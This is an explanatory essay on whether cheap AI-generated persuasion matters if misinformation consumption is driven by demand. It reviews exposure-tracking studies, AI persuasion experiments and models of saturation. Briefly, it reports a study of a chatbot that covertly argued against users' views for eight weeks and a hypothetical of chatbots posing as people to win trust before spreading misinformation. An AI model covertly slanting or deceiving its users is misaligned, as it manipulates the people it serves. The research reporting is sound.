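# Does cheap AI-generated persuasion matter if demand drives misinformation?

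## What does it mean to say that misinformation is driven by demand?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is deliberate misinformation. Forged documents, rumour sheets and doctored photographs all predate the computer, and AI's most obvious effect has been to make such things cheaper to produce. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned to write and converse from vast amounts of text. A chatbot or assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is an LLM that people talk to. One person with an LLM can produce as many articles, posts and replies as a staff of writers once did, and related systems produce pictures, voices and video. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes synthetic content as a background presence on most social media sites, much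 of it designed to catch attention or rank high in search.

*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites a 2024 survey in which 86 percent of AI researchers expressed significant or extreme concern that AI would help spread falsehoods, and 79 percent expressed the same level of concern about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Some researchers who study media audiences are much less worried, and they explain why in terms of supply and demand. Supply is all the content that people have produced and made available. Demand is what people want to read, watch or hear, and how much time they will give it. On the demand-side view, the number of people who want misinformation limits how much of it people consume, and the amount that exists hardly matters. On the supply-side view, cheaper, better or more abundant persuasive content will itself change what people believe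 or do.

"Demand for misinformation" is an odd phrase, since hardly anyone sets out to read something false. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report on how propagandists could use LLMs, more carefully describes a demand for information that is easy to get and useful for people's goals. An influence operation (an organised, usually covert, effort to shape opinion) can supply this information with less regard for the facts. For example, someone who already distrusts vaccines may want articles that support that distrust. True articles would meet this demand equally well if there were enough of them.

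The dispute involves two measurements, exposure and persuasive effect. Exposure is whether, and how often, a person sees a message or has a conversation. The persuasive effect is the change in attitude or behaviour that the exposure causes, relative to a control group. In the experiments of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, people in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Some of them talked to an LLM that argued for one side. The persuasive effect was the difference between their average rating afterwards and the average in a group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten percentage points on this scale means that average opinion moved by ten points, not that ten people in a hundred changed sides. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone signs a petition, it means that ten more people in every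 hundred sign.

### The argument from demand

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) set out the demand-side view of AI less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They responded to fears that generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more closely tailored to each reader.

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that extra supply can raise consumption of misinformation only if there is a shortage, either because too little misinformation exists or because people want kinds of it that they cannot find. They see no evidence of either. Misinformation is cheap to make and rarely sits behind a paywall, and many misleading posts already go unnoticed. Yet the average internet user consumes very little of it, while a small and very active group accounts for most of the consumption. Members of that group differ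 from other people in traits such as low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to misinformation. They are also easy to satisfy, because the details of a false story matter less to them than the broad narrative it supports.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also compare countries. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere, but they are more popular where corruption is worse, so demand seems to vary while supply stays about the same. This evidence is suggestive at best, because corrupt countries may also have politicians and newspapers that produce more conspiracy theories, in which case supply varies too.

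The paper points out that people who make misinformation could already have improved its quality with tools like Photoshop, which has been available for decades. One reason they often don't may be that polished content looks less authentic. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved version. Reliable outlets can also use AI. The paper estimates that, because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

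On personalisation, the authors reply that an LLM can write a different appeal for every voter, but the advertising systems and platforms that deliver it work as they did before, and reaching people still costs money. Earlier research on microtargeting, which means sending different political messages to small groups or individuals, found small effects that depended heavily on context. The authors expect the effects of political advertising in general to stay small, "because persuasion is difficult".

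Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. False and misleading content is already plentiful and cheap.
2. Most people see little of it.
3. The people who consume a lot of it seek it out.
4. Attention is finite, so a new item mostly takes the place of another.
5. Persuasion is hard, even when a message does reach someone.
6. Therefore, making such content cheaper still will change little.

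The first four premises concern exposure and the fifth concerns effect. An experiment showing that AI persuades very well would count against premise 5, but the conclusion could still hold because of the other four, since an argument can't influence people who never read it. The conclusion is much less secure if people encounter AI persuasion by a route to which premises 2 to 4 do not apply. The evidence for those premises all comes from items such as articles, posts and advertisements, which compete to be seen.

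Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with rich and competitive media, and that they could not rule out greater harm elsewhere. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines one such place, Sudan. A deepfake is a realistic fabricated image, recording or video of a person. The study found relatively few deepfakes in Sudanese online propaganda, so the amount of synthetic material does not explain the harm there. But accusations that genuine material was AI-made added to the harm. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier had considered this possibility, which researchers call the liar's dividend, and replied that politicians were dismissing authentic evidence as fake long before generative AI. That is true, but such denials are presumably easier to believe once everyone knows that deepfakes take minutes to make.

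### The argument from supply

Someone who thinks the supply of misinformation matters can accept that the world has enough false articles and still argue that an LLM differs in kind from one more article. Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections immediately, try another argument if the first one fails, and continue for as long as the person is willing to type. It can do this with a million people at the same time.

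*Artificial Influence* (2023) made an early version of this case. Mass persuasion has usually depended on people persuading others, who then persuade more people. If AI systems could talk directly to millions of individuals, and had the kind of personal relationships with them that users formed with the companion chatbot Xiaoice, opinion might shift much faster and with almost no human persuaders. The evidence at that point was thin. Some of it was marketing data, such as the share of customers frustrated by recommendations that ignore their tastes, and people's tastes in products are a poor guide to their political beliefs.

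Later experiments gave the claim better support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations with AI models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than static messages written by the same models, depending on the model. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information very fast. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI restricted to human speed and message lengths. So some of the "difference in kind" is a very large difference in degree, though AI systems outside the experiment don't have that restriction.

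People may also behave differently towards a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An LLM wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they assumed that a chatbot's position was fixed and saw no point in trying to change it. It is unclear how far this extends to politics, where people's opinions are more often part of their sense of who they are.

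Premise 1 also faces an economic objection. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) accepts that there is enough content in total but denies that there is enough for any particular person. Each of us would enjoy things that nobody makes because the audience is too small to repay the cost, and when the cost falls to nearly nothing, somebody makes them. Applied to misinformation, this would mean that some demand is unmet, such as demand for a rumour about one's own town council in one's own dialect. Simon, Altay and Mercier would presumably answer that a believer can make do with a generic rumour. Whether the "plentiful" supply in premise 1 is enough to meet demand depends on how interchangeable false stories are, which is an empirical question.

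The most troubling supply-side possibility appears only in a footnote in the 2023 paper. Chatbots could pose as real people on social media, build relationships with large numbers of users, and only then begin to feed them misinformation. The authors called this "entirely speculative at the moment", which was fair in 2023, and did not discuss it. Their argument therefore never covered cases in which the persuader already has the person's attention and trust.

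Researchers have since begun to test situations closer to it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, support for the policy had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single assigned conversation that was openly persuasive. The chatbot was a helpful assistant with a hidden slant rather than a false friend, so the study answers only part of the question in the footnote.

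### People reached, times effect per person

Both camps can agree on a formula. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on how researchers assess digital persuasion, argues that impact depends on how persuasive a message is per person and also on how many people see it. In its simplest form:

total influence = number of people exposed × average effect per person exposed

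If an advertisement reaches 1,000,000 people and raises the share who answer yes to a question by 0.1 percentage points, it changes 1,000 minds (1,000,000 × 0.001). A chatbot that reaches 10,000 people and raises that share by 10 points also changes 1,000 minds (10,000 × 0.10), although its effect per person is a hundred times as large.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this reasoning to Facebook during the first three months of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. They showed survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, then multiplied each link's predicted effect by its views. Content that fact-checkers had flagged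 as misinformation did the most harm per view, but it received only 0.3 percent of 2.7 billion views. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical content reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much overall. One article from a well-regarded news source, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, drew 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged items. These are predictions based on stated intentions, not observed vaccinations, but the difference is so large that unflagged content would probably still come out as more harmful even if the estimates were far off.

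The result supports the demand side in that exposure mattered far more than persuasiveness, as premises 2 to 4 would suggest. But the premise that most people see little misinformation seems true only if "misinformation" means outright falsehoods from disreputable sources. If it also includes misleading headlines on accurate articles, millions of people saw misinformation without looking for it.

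The formula also explains why each camp can gather evidence without doing much to persuade the other, since the first factor can be small while the second is large. Demand-side researchers mostly measure the first factor, using records of what people see and click, and find that it is small. Supply-side researchers mostly measure the second, using forced-exposure experiments in which they assign participants, and usually pay them, to read a message or hold a conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) says such studies have reported effects on attitudes of ten percentage points or more.

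The second factor, though, has to be the effect on the people who are actually exposed, so the ten points from an experiment should not be multiplied by everyone who owns a phone. Outside the laboratory, selective exposure (the tendency to choose sources that fit what one already thinks) means that much of a partisan chatbot's audience would already agree with it. The chatbot could shift their views only a little further, whereas it could shift paid participants more because they did not choose which side the AI would argue.

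### The demand side in 2026

The experiments have changed what demand-side researchers defend. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, now accepts that AI persuades people in conversation, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult part. This position concedes much of premise 5 and relies more on premise 4. The 2023 doubts about personalisation have held up better. Simon notes that in the largest of the experiments, tailoring replies to a person's attitudes and demographics added little persuasive effect, while filling them with facts added a lot.

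In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, the political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the broader prediction that AI will reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour more than it transforms them. They expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news even when AI is widely used, and they expect durable change in public opinion at scale to remain difficult. An experiment that shifts volunteers' opinions by ten points in an afternoon doesn't contradict this, because it shows neither that the change lasts nor that it can be achieved at scale. These are forecasts, and a few years of heavy chatbot use could prove them wrong.

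Nyhan and colleagues grant two exceptions, both important. The first is for actors with little capacity, for whom AI makes it easier to produce content and monitor what others say. A poorly funded security service or a minor party may never have had the writers for a propaganda campaign, or the staff to read what its opponents post. Production did limit what such an actor could do, so the first premise of the demand-side argument fails in its case. The argument doesn't cover monitoring, because a government that can read everything its critics write gains power over them without persuading anyone.

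The second exception is state control over AI development, which may build a regime's preferred narratives into the technology. State control of the press can have a similar effect, even on models the government had no part in developing. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports an audit of 38 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its language. The auditors asked GPT-5.5, made by the American company OpenAI, about each country's politics in English and in the local language. Where a state stops its press from criticising the government, a model has less criticism in that language to learn from. The auditors found that this affects the answers, though the censors probably meant only to control their newspapers.

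## Who consumes misinformation, and do they go looking for it?

Researchers can check two premises of the demand-side argument by observing people's behaviour: most people see little misinformation, and the people who see a lot of it seek it out. Surveys are a poor way to do this because people report their own news habits inaccurately. Researchers instead record which sites a sample of people visit, or which links appear in their feeds, and count how many match a list of websites that fact-checkers or professional raters consider untrustworthy.

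### How much of it people see

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched US voter registration records to Twitter accounts and followed 16,442 of them from August to early December 2016. They reconstructed each person's feed from a sample of tweets by the accounts that person followed, and looked for political links to 300 "fake news" sources. These links made up 5 percent of all political links in the feeds, and 80 percent of them appeared in the feeds of 1 percent of the people. About 80 percent of the links that people in the study shared to these sources were posted by 0.1 percent of them. Among everyone except the heaviest consumers and sharers, an average of 1.2 percent of the political links in a person's feed came from fake news sources.

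Grinberg and colleagues could see what appeared in a person's feed but not what the person read. They estimated that an ordinary user saw about ten links to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign, assuming people see one tweet in twenty. The median member of the heaviest-consuming group had almost 4,700 political links a day in their feed, far more than anyone could read, compared with 49 for the median person in the sample. The researchers also think many of the heaviest sharers were probably partly automated accounts. So reading was probably less concentrated than the 80 percent figure suggests, though still very uneven.

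Web browsing records come closer to showing what people read. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (2020), Guess, Nyhan and Reifler combined survey answers with web traffic from the 2016 campaign. They found that 44.3 percent of American adults visited at least one site on their list of untrustworthy sites in the five weeks around the election, but that these sites accounted for only 5.9 percent of visits to news sites on average.

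Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, repeated the study four years later with 1,151 adults. Their list of 1,796 sites was more than three times as long as the earlier one, yet the share of adults who visited at least one listed site fell to 26.2 percent. Visitors also made fewer visits, about 23 on average rather than 32, and stayed for 39 seconds rather than 64. Trump supporters were still about twice as likely to visit as Biden supporters, and people aged 65 and over about twice as likely as people under 30. Visits to ordinary news sites hardly changed, so a general drop in news reading does not explain the fall. The results still imply nearly 68 million visitors and 1.5 billion visits nationwide.

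Browsing records leave out television. In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) combined nationally representative data on what Americans consumed on phones, computers and televisions. News of every kind made up at most 14.2 percent of daily media consumption, and fake news websites about 0.1 percent. False articles therefore compete mostly with media other than news.

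Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed this literature and found much the same concentration on other platforms and subjects:

| What researchers counted (US) | Period | Who accounted for how much |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter | 2016 | 1% of users had 80% of exposures |
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts | 2016 | 1% of users had 70% of exposures, 10% had 98% |
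| Visits to 490 untrustworthy websites | 2016 | The 20% of people with the most conservative news diets made 62% of visits |
| Vaccine-sceptical content | 2016–2019 | Less than 1% of people consumed 85% |
| Extremist YouTube channels | July–December 2020 | 6.3% of users had 79.8% of exposures |

Some of the reviewers worked on these studies themselves: Brendan Nyhan on the 2016 browsing study, and David Rothschild and Duncan Watts on the one that included television. But other teams found the same pattern on Twitter, and a separate group at Stanford did the 2020 browsing study.

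Budak and colleagues criticise journalists for reporting large numbers without saying what share of the total they represent. For example, posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election. But these posts made up an estimated 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in the Facebook news feed. If a message needs repetition to have any lasting effect, as Budak and colleagues think it usually does, its share of the feed is the better guide to its influence. The number of people reached matters more for rare, severe harms, which an average would not predict. For example, a man took a rifle to a Washington pizzeria because of "Pizzagate", a false story about child abuse there.

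All these exposure figures date from 2016 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released and Twitter changed hands, so they can't show whether AI has since raised exposure. Moore and colleagues suspected that by 2020 some misinformation had already moved to platforms their method couldn't cover, such as WhatsApp and TikTok. Updating the figures has also become harder because, as *Misinformed about misinformation* reports, platforms now give researchers less data.

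### Whether they go looking

People might see little misinformation because they don't want it or because platforms and editors keep it from them, so low exposure doesn't prove low demand. Even *Misinformation reloaded?*, the paper that set out the demand-side view of AI, credits the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals. To separate demand from supply, researchers need to compare the misinformation available to people with what they consumed, or change the supply and see whether consumption changes with it.

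Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, made the first kind of comparison. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, participants installed a browser extension that recorded the results Google showed them, the results they clicked, and the other sites they visited. People clicked on and visited more unreliable sources, and more sources that fitted their politics, than Google had shown them. This is fairly clear evidence of selective exposure, because the extension recorded both what people were shown and what they chose. People also choose their search terms, which complicates the comparison a little, since loaded queries tend to bring slanted results. But that would mean demand partly shapes what Google shows them too, which strengthens the researchers' conclusion.

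The closest thing to an experiment on supply came in January 2021, when Parler, a social network popular on the American far right, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol. Budak and colleagues cite research that found no discernible fall in the total consumption of fringe content. Parler's users went to similar sites instead, which suggests that supply was not what limited consumption.

Most of the evidence about recommendation systems also suggests that they don't steer people toward misinformation. In one experiment, consenting Facebook and Instagram users who had a reverse-chronological feed for three months saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the normal algorithmic feed did, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a YouTube study, bots with the viewing histories of real people followed the site's recommendations and ended up watching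 less partisan material than the people had. Rothschild, the Microsoft economist among the reviewers, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people very rarely come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

Some of the YouTube figures don't settle whether viewers seek out extremist videos. Budak and colleagues note that only 0.4 percent of recommendations led to extremist channels, but a small share of a very large number of recommendations could still bring those channels many of their viewers. They also cite a finding that 41 percent of views of far-right videos followed a link from another site. YouTube's algorithm was not responsible for those views, but the viewers may have come across a link someone else had posted rather than looked for the video. The stronger evidence is that viewers of extremist channels had often expressed hostility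 to women or racial resentment in earlier surveys, and that many of them subscribed to the channels.

Heavy consumers don't seem to lack better information either. In the Twitter data, even people on the extreme right got 72 percent of their political links from a group of mostly mainstream outlets. People with ten times as many political links in their feeds had double the share from fake news sources. Grinberg and colleagues interpret this as stronger selective exposure among people who care more about politics. Many of the people who see the most misinformation are therefore news enthusiasts who also see plenty of accurate reporting.

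All of this evidence measures demand at one moment and doesn't show where it came from. A recommendation system learns from what people clicked last month, but those clicks depended partly on what it had shown them. Budak and colleagues acknowledge this loop, which is a serious problem for any study that treats today's choices as the user's own. For example, the three-month Facebook experiment would not detect a preference that took five years to form.

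An experiment with politically neutral bots suggests that social media users can receive misinformation without looking for it. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, researchers released these bots on Twitter, each starting with a single account to follow. Almost 15 percent of the links in the feeds of bots that started with the right-wing outlet Breitbart came from low-credibility sources, significantly more than for bots that started with a centre-right, centrist or left-leaning account. A person who followed Breitbart out of curiosity could have received much the same feed, and in a tracking study would look like someone who wanted misinformation.

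Politicians can have a similar effect on their followers. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that the share of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9 percent in 2016–2018 to 11.3 percent in 2020–2022. For Democrats, it stayed below 1 percent. Someone who followed the same Republican throughout would have seen more misinformation without wanting more, and might have come to want it. Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that conservatives in general may visit more untrustworthy sites partly because there are more such sites on the right.

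The decline between 2016 and 2020 also seems partly due to a change in distribution. Facebook was the most prominent gateway to untrustworthy sites in 2016, according to the University of Exeter's *Facebook “prominent gateway” to untrustworthy websites during 2016 US presidential election*. It referred 15.1 percent of visits to these sites that year, but only 5.6 percent in 2020, after it had begun labelling dubious content. Yet exposure did not fall significantly among the tenth of Americans with the most conservative news diets, 85 percent of whom had visited an untrustworthy site in 2016. Casual visitors may have depended on Facebook's links, unlike committed ones. The decline could also mean that people read the headlines on Facebook without clicking, which browsing records would miss.

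Some people who look up misinformation are trying to find out whether it is true. Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged news articles, some after searching online. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources, which can happen when little reliable content exists on a subject, a situation known as a data void. People who check stories this way would appear in browsing records as visitors to untrustworthy sites, though it would be odd to say that they wanted to be misled. A defender of the demand-side view could reply that the researchers gave participants the articles and asked them to check, which few people do unprompted.

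### What the lists leave out

Tracking studies measure exposure to misinformation by counting visits to websites listed as untrustworthy. This overstates exposure because those sites also publish true stories, but it also misses the false or misleading stories that trustworthy sites sometimes publish.

The second error is probably larger. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that flagged misinformation on Facebook lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US user, and that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered them by about 2.3 points. A list of bad websites would also have missed much of the unflagged material, because it came from respectable publishers.

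Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, in *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, argue for a wider definition of misinformation. People can mislead with true statements by selecting or slanting them, and a false narrative can spread to people who never saw the original source, so they think a study that counts visits to disreputable sites will systematically underestimate the problem. They overstate their case when they write that Grinberg and colleagues looked only at sites known for fabricated stories. Grinberg and colleagues' Twitter study also included two wider categories of source, which made up most of the exposure it found, though neither was meant to cover a misleading headline in a respectable newspaper.

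In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue against researchers who think the threat is exaggerated. They say that misinformation is common enough to matter under any reasonably inclusive definition, and that it changes important beliefs and behaviour. The two sides disagree less about the numbers than their papers' titles suggest. Budak and colleagues themselves say that politicians and the mainstream press spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than those falsehoods reach directly online. They want research and policy to focus on those sources and on the small groups with very high exposure.

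The Facebook study showed that misinformation is much more common if misleading headlines count, which weakens the premise that most people see little of it. But a misleading headline reaches many people because its outlet already has an audience, which an anonymous person with an LLM usually lacks. The wider definition therefore doesn't make the cost of writing misinformation any more important.

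The evidence on exposure also comes from few countries. One cross-national study in the review estimated that untrustworthy sites received 0.1 to 4.4 percent of web traffic, but it covered only the US, the UK, France and Germany. Budak and colleagues expect higher levels elsewhere, especially where reliable outlets are scarce or the government restricts the press. Platforms also do less about misinformation there. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13 percent of that time went to content from outside the US. As of 2021 it was available in 110 languages but had human reviewers for only 70. Some phone plans have included Facebook for free while charging for other sites, which makes it hard to treat what their users read as a measure of demand. The low exposure figures can't be assumed to hold in such places.

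### Seeking it out and being changed by it

If the heaviest consumers of misinformation do go looking for it, one could argue that it doesn't change them, because they already agreed with it. Altay and Mercier (2026) defend a careful version of this view in *Misinformation is a symptom*, a commentary on Ecker and colleagues. They accept that misinformation shapes the particular form a false belief takes, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but deny that it is the cause of vaccine refusal. In their view, distrust and polarisation lead people both to want such stories and to refuse vaccines.

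Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that distrust makes people receptive to false stories, which then deepen the distrust. The earlier paper, *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, compares the situation to a fire, which needs both oxygen and a match. Misinformation can still affect someone who was already susceptible to it.

Both accounts predict that distrustful people will read more misinformation and refuse more vaccines, so a correlation between the two can't show which account is right. A better test would compare people whose exposure differs for reasons unrelated to their attitudes. Tay and colleagues point to cable television, where a channel's position varies more or less at random from one American locality to another, and people watch more of a channel that is easier to find. Researchers used this variation to show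 that exposure to unreliable news reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Local distrust can't easily explain that result, because it doesn't determine a channel's number. The result also counts against a strict demand-side view, since it means that convenience alone changed how much people watched.

Other evidence fits Altay and Mercier better. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* linked Americans' feeds to repeated surveys during the 2016 election and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Most of the exposure was among people who strongly identified as Republicans, many of whom may already have agreed with the campaign. The study was observational and could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that a campaign can reach the people most inclined to agree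 with it and still achieve very little.

The size of the effect researchers find also depends on what they measure. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* concludes that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs about facts and considerably smaller ones on attitudes. Someone may come to believe a false claim about a politician they already dislike without disliking that politician any more. Misinformation may also cause harm without persuading anyone. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that it can leave people unsure what to trust, which a survey about one policy or candidate would not detect.

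The most direct test of whether the news people choose affects them comes from television. In a 2020 experiment reported in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who later ran the eight-week chatbot study, recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and offered a random subset $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week for a month. They used viewing data to find regular viewers and quizzes to check that participants were watching. Most of these viewers were strong partisans who had chosen Fox themselves, so if people were immune to the sources they seek out, a month of watching CNN should have changed little.

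Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN changed their views quite a lot. They were about 5 percentage points more likely than viewers who received no such offer to believe that people suffer from long COVID, and about 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also came to see different issues as important. So their earlier views had depended partly on what they were watching, even though they had chosen to watch it. Because the experiment replaced some Fox with CNN, it can't separate the effect of watching less Fox from the effect of watching more CNN. It also concerned partisan news, most of which is not misinformation in the narrow sense.

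When the payments stopped, most participants went back to Fox, and the effects had largely faded two months later. Demand therefore explains well whom a source will reach when nobody is paying them to watch, but not how the source affects them. The experiment also changed a large part of what people watched for a month, which is far more than most propagandists could arrange. One more false article changes very little for someone who already reads many like it.

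## Does more supply change anything when there is already too much?

An extra false article changes little for someone who already reads many because of saturation, the state in which more content adds almost no consumption. A small model shows when saturation holds. Take one person and one subject, such as vaccines, over one week. Let S be the number of misleading items the person could easily find, D the number they would want to read, and A the number they have time for. The number they actually read, C, is the smallest of the three:

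C = min(S, D, A)

Suppose S is 500, D is 10 and A is 20. The person reads 10 items. If LLMs double the supply to 1,000, the person still reads 10.

If supply (S) is only 3 items, the person wants more than is available and will read each new item until the total reaches 10. New content can also raise demand (D) by suiting the person better than the old content. Someone who wanted 10 generic articles about vaccines might want 15 if some were about the local hospital. Once D passes 20, the person doesn't have time to read everything they want, and can read more only by giving up something else.

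Even when saturation keeps C at 10, the person may read a different 10 articles. If the new articles are more convincing than the ones they replace, the person's beliefs could change more even though they don't spend more time reading.

The model also assumes that people choose what they see. Social media feeds show people some items they didn't ask for, so a person with a D of zero may still see a few pieces of misinformation. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square* (2019) simulated manipulation of a social network and found that flooding it with appealing low-quality content did damage, but getting users to follow fake accounts did the most damage. An LLM makes flooding cheap. Fake accounts still need to get people's attention to gain followers, though an LLM may help with that too.

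Content that nobody wants can also be a nuisance. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents an economic model in which the total volume of AI content acts as pollution, making every consumer worse off. If the pollution is bad enough, cheaper production lowers total welfare even though it also lowers prices. This result is a theorem about the model, so it doesn't show whether AI content is that harmful in reality.

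If supply far exceeds demand, removing some of it should also change little. Twitter removed 70,000 accounts in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that posts from the community that had included Donald Trump's account fell sharply, but cautions against judging the removals by that community alone. It also cites earlier research that found the removals reduced the spread of misinformation across Twitter. That is evidence against saturation, unless people found similar content elsewhere. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* describes a wider disagreement about such removals, partly because banned users may move to less regulated platforms.

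### The arithmetic of rare misinformation

The claim that AI would have to improve misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as reliable news rests on a model by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*. They simulated 1,000 people who come across news items and accept or reject each one. A "global information score" rises when people accept reliable items and falls when they accept misinformation. On average it is:

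score = 100 × [(1 − m) × R − m × F]

Here m is misinformation's share of the news people see, R is the proportion of reliable items they accept, and F is the proportion of misinformation they accept. Acerbi and colleagues set m at 5 percent, R at 60 percent and F at 30 percent, based on earlier studies. These values give a score of 100 × (0.57 − 0.015), or 55.5.

If people stopped believing misinformation entirely, the score would rise by only 1.5 points, to 57. Raising acceptance of reliable news by 1.6 percentage points would have the same effect. The paper gives this figure as one point, but by its own formula, a one-point increase is enough only when misinformation makes up less than about 3 percent of the news.

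The 20-to-100 ratio follows from the same formula. Each extra point of acceptance for reliable news raises the score in proportion to 1 − m, and each extra point for misinformation lowers it in proportion to m. The two cancel out when acceptance of misinformation rises (1 − m)/m times as much:

| Misinformation's share of news seen | How many times as much its acceptance must rise | Rise in acceptance of reliable news that equals ending all belief in misinformation |
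|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 1 | 30 points |

For example, suppose AI helps journalists explain things better, so people accept one percentage point more of what they write. If misinformation makes up 5 percent of the news people see, acceptance of it would have to rise by 19 points, from 30 to 49 percent, to cancel the gain. If it makes up 1 percent, acceptance would have to rise by 99 points, which is impossible because it already starts at 30 percent.

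The calculation holds m fixed, so it covers how convincing misinformation is, not how much of it people see. A change in m matters much more. If misinformation's share doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the score would fall by 4.5, three times what it would gain if nobody believed any misinformation. Two thirds of that loss would come from reliable news that people no longer saw. The ratio therefore can't show that extra supply is harmless, because the calculation assumes that extra supply doesn't change m.

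In an appendix, *Second extension of the model* (2022), Acerbi and colleagues let misinformation's share, m, change. Each time someone accepted a reliable item, m fell by 0.01 percentage points, and each time someone accepted misinformation, it rose by at least as much. When the rise was up to ten times as large as the fall, misinformation always died out. When it was 100 times as large, which they call unrealistic, misinformation usually took over completely. They tested nothing in between, but the starting values imply a tipping point of about 38 times. This feedback represents people sharing what they believe, or algorithms recommending it, whereas an LLM can add to the supply of misinformation before anyone believes it.

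The score also weights every item equally, which assumes that harm is proportional to consumption. If accepting a false item did 19 times as much harm as accepting a reliable one did good, the ratio at a 5 percent share would fall from 19 to 1. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a reliable item could counter every false one, so accepting the correction would do as much good as accepting the falsehood did harm. They add that even alarming misinformation mostly seems to have minimal effects. The first reply works only if the correction reaches the same people before they act on the falsehood, for example by swallowing a poisonous "cure".

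A small group of people also see far more unreliable news than the average. For someone who gets half their news from unreliable sources, the ratio of reliable to unreliable news is 1, so the effects of AI would cancel out if it helped both kinds equally. The 5 percent figure comes from the US and Europe and covers news sources, not group chats, memes or people's own posts. The calculation is good evidence that slightly more convincing fake news would not much affect the average Western news reader, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else.

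### What happens to reliable news

The share m can also rise because people see less reliable news. If they read half as much of it and the same amount of misinformation, m would rise from 5 to 9.5 percent. The demand-side argument is that people don't want more misinformation, which doesn't show that anyone will keep paying for journalism.

In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) model producers who earn money from visits, for example through advertising. When AI answers a question using a newspaper's reporting, the reader may never visit the newspaper. Even if nobody lies, the newspaper then earns less and produces less, and the public's stock of information shrinks because old news goes out of date.

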